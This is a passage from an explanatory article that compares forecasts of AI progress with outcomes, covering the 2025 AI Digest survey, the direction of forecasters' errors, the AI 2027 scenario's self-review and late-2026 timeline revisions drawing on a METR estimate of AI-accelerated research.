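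This is a good explanation of why many curves look abrupt, and it means that developers could sometimes predict a jump by measuring partial success. The jumps still matter, because a person who needs the product of two numbers can't use an answer with only most of the digits right, and for them the ability does arrive quickly. It is also easier to find a measure that improves smoothly after the fact than to know beforehand which measure will matter.

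The argument also doesn't apply to every surprise. The jump on MATH came mostly from new training data and new ways of using a model, and nobody could have predicted from the curve for an existing method when Google would try them.

### Forecasts for 2025

By the end of 2024, forecasters had seen several years of rapid progress. Epoch AI reviewed the predictions that 421 people made around then in a survey by the AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments. Most respondents had heard about the survey through the site's newsletter or posts on X. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so the group expected much faster progress than most experts had predicted in 2021.

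| | When the survey opened | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
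| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for research problems and mathematics were almost exactly right, partly because the results of OpenAI's o3 model became known while the survey was open. They raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. The median forecast was too high for fixing software and too low for hacking. Some respondents had expected AI companies to keep quiet about high hacking scores, since these would invite scrutiny.

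The respondents' largest error was underestimating revenue growth. The survey's starting figure for revenue was out of date, and Epoch AI estimates that the true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the corrected figure would have given only $19.2 billion. The respondents also overestimated how much more worried the public would become about technology.

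Respondents who expected human-level machines before 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the rest, but were no more accurate. Epoch AI also notes that people can agree about benchmarks and still disagree about the future. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, has argued that highly capable AI is decades away. He thinks so because he doubts that benchmark scores show how close it is, not because he expects the scores to rise slowly.

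### Have the errors had a consistent direction?

The Hypermind contestants, Steinhardt, the researchers in the second AI Impacts survey and both groups in the XPT all underestimated progress in language and mathematics between 2021 and 2022. Caplan likewise underestimated how well the models would do on exams.

Recent results in mathematics extend this pattern. In 2016 the median researcher gave AI a 10% chance of finding and proving theorems good enough for the top journals by 2026, and a 50% chance by 2066. The AI-written proofs of October and November 2026 came at the very start of that range. They don't quite meet the milestone, because they settled questions that people had posed, and the milestone also requires the AI to come up with the theorems.

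The forecasters who underestimated language models overestimated progress in some other areas, so their error was not simply pessimism about technology. In the 2021 contest, progress was slower than contestants expected on a benchmark that tested whether image-recognition software could resist pictures altered to fool it. XPT participants overestimated green technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

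Some of the boldest forecasts of AI progress were also too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and leading to superintelligence within a few years. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's review of their own scenario, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as they predicted. By July they put the figure at about 75%.

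Generalists and experts were slow to accept how quickly language models were improving at tasks with clear right answers, though many adjusted after 2022. A forecaster who had learned from 2022 to expect faster progress on everything, rather than just on those tasks, would have made worse forecasts about fixing software and public concern.

### The revisions of November 2026

Some forecasters changed their expectations several times during 2026. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, reported only a slight further change. Kokotajlo, who expected rapid progress sooner than his colleagues, then gave even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. The forecasters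 use this term for AI so good at research that a company would choose it over a team of the best human researchers working without AI.

Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought such a system would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Their main evidence was a report on Anthropic by METR, which had run the trial with open-source programmers.

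According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been gaining about 29 points a year on a combined index of test scores, up from about 15. The new pace is 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. That share of the increase is about 0.7 times the old pace, so AI would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

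The calculation depends heavily on two uncertain numbers. When METR tried other assumptions about how difficult the test questions were, the estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one. At 1.1, the same 80% share would mean AI was speeding up progress by only 8%. METR stressed that the 80% was a guess. The public version of its report also leaves out evidence for one of its key steps, the claim that growth in computing could not explain the acceleration. The result concerns progress on tests, most of which have clear goals and checkable answers.

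Others revised their views at about the same time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collected several of these revisions, along with many sceptical responses. One revision came from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had said earlier that models were becoming impressive as fast as optimists predicted, but useful only as fast as sceptics predicted. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

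In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that rapid self-improvement would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. Lifland and colleagues were more confident, giving a 35% to 65% chance, depending on the author, that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

These positions are closer than they may seem. Erdil considered it most likely that no such AI would exist by 2029, and the most cautious member of the AI Futures Project also gave that outcome a substantial probability. Under the log loss used in Carlini's game, a 20% forecast scores 0.22 if the event does not happen and 1.61 if it does, while a 35% forecast scores 0.43 and 1.05. A single result will not show whose forecasting method is better, since all of these forecasts allow for both outcomes.
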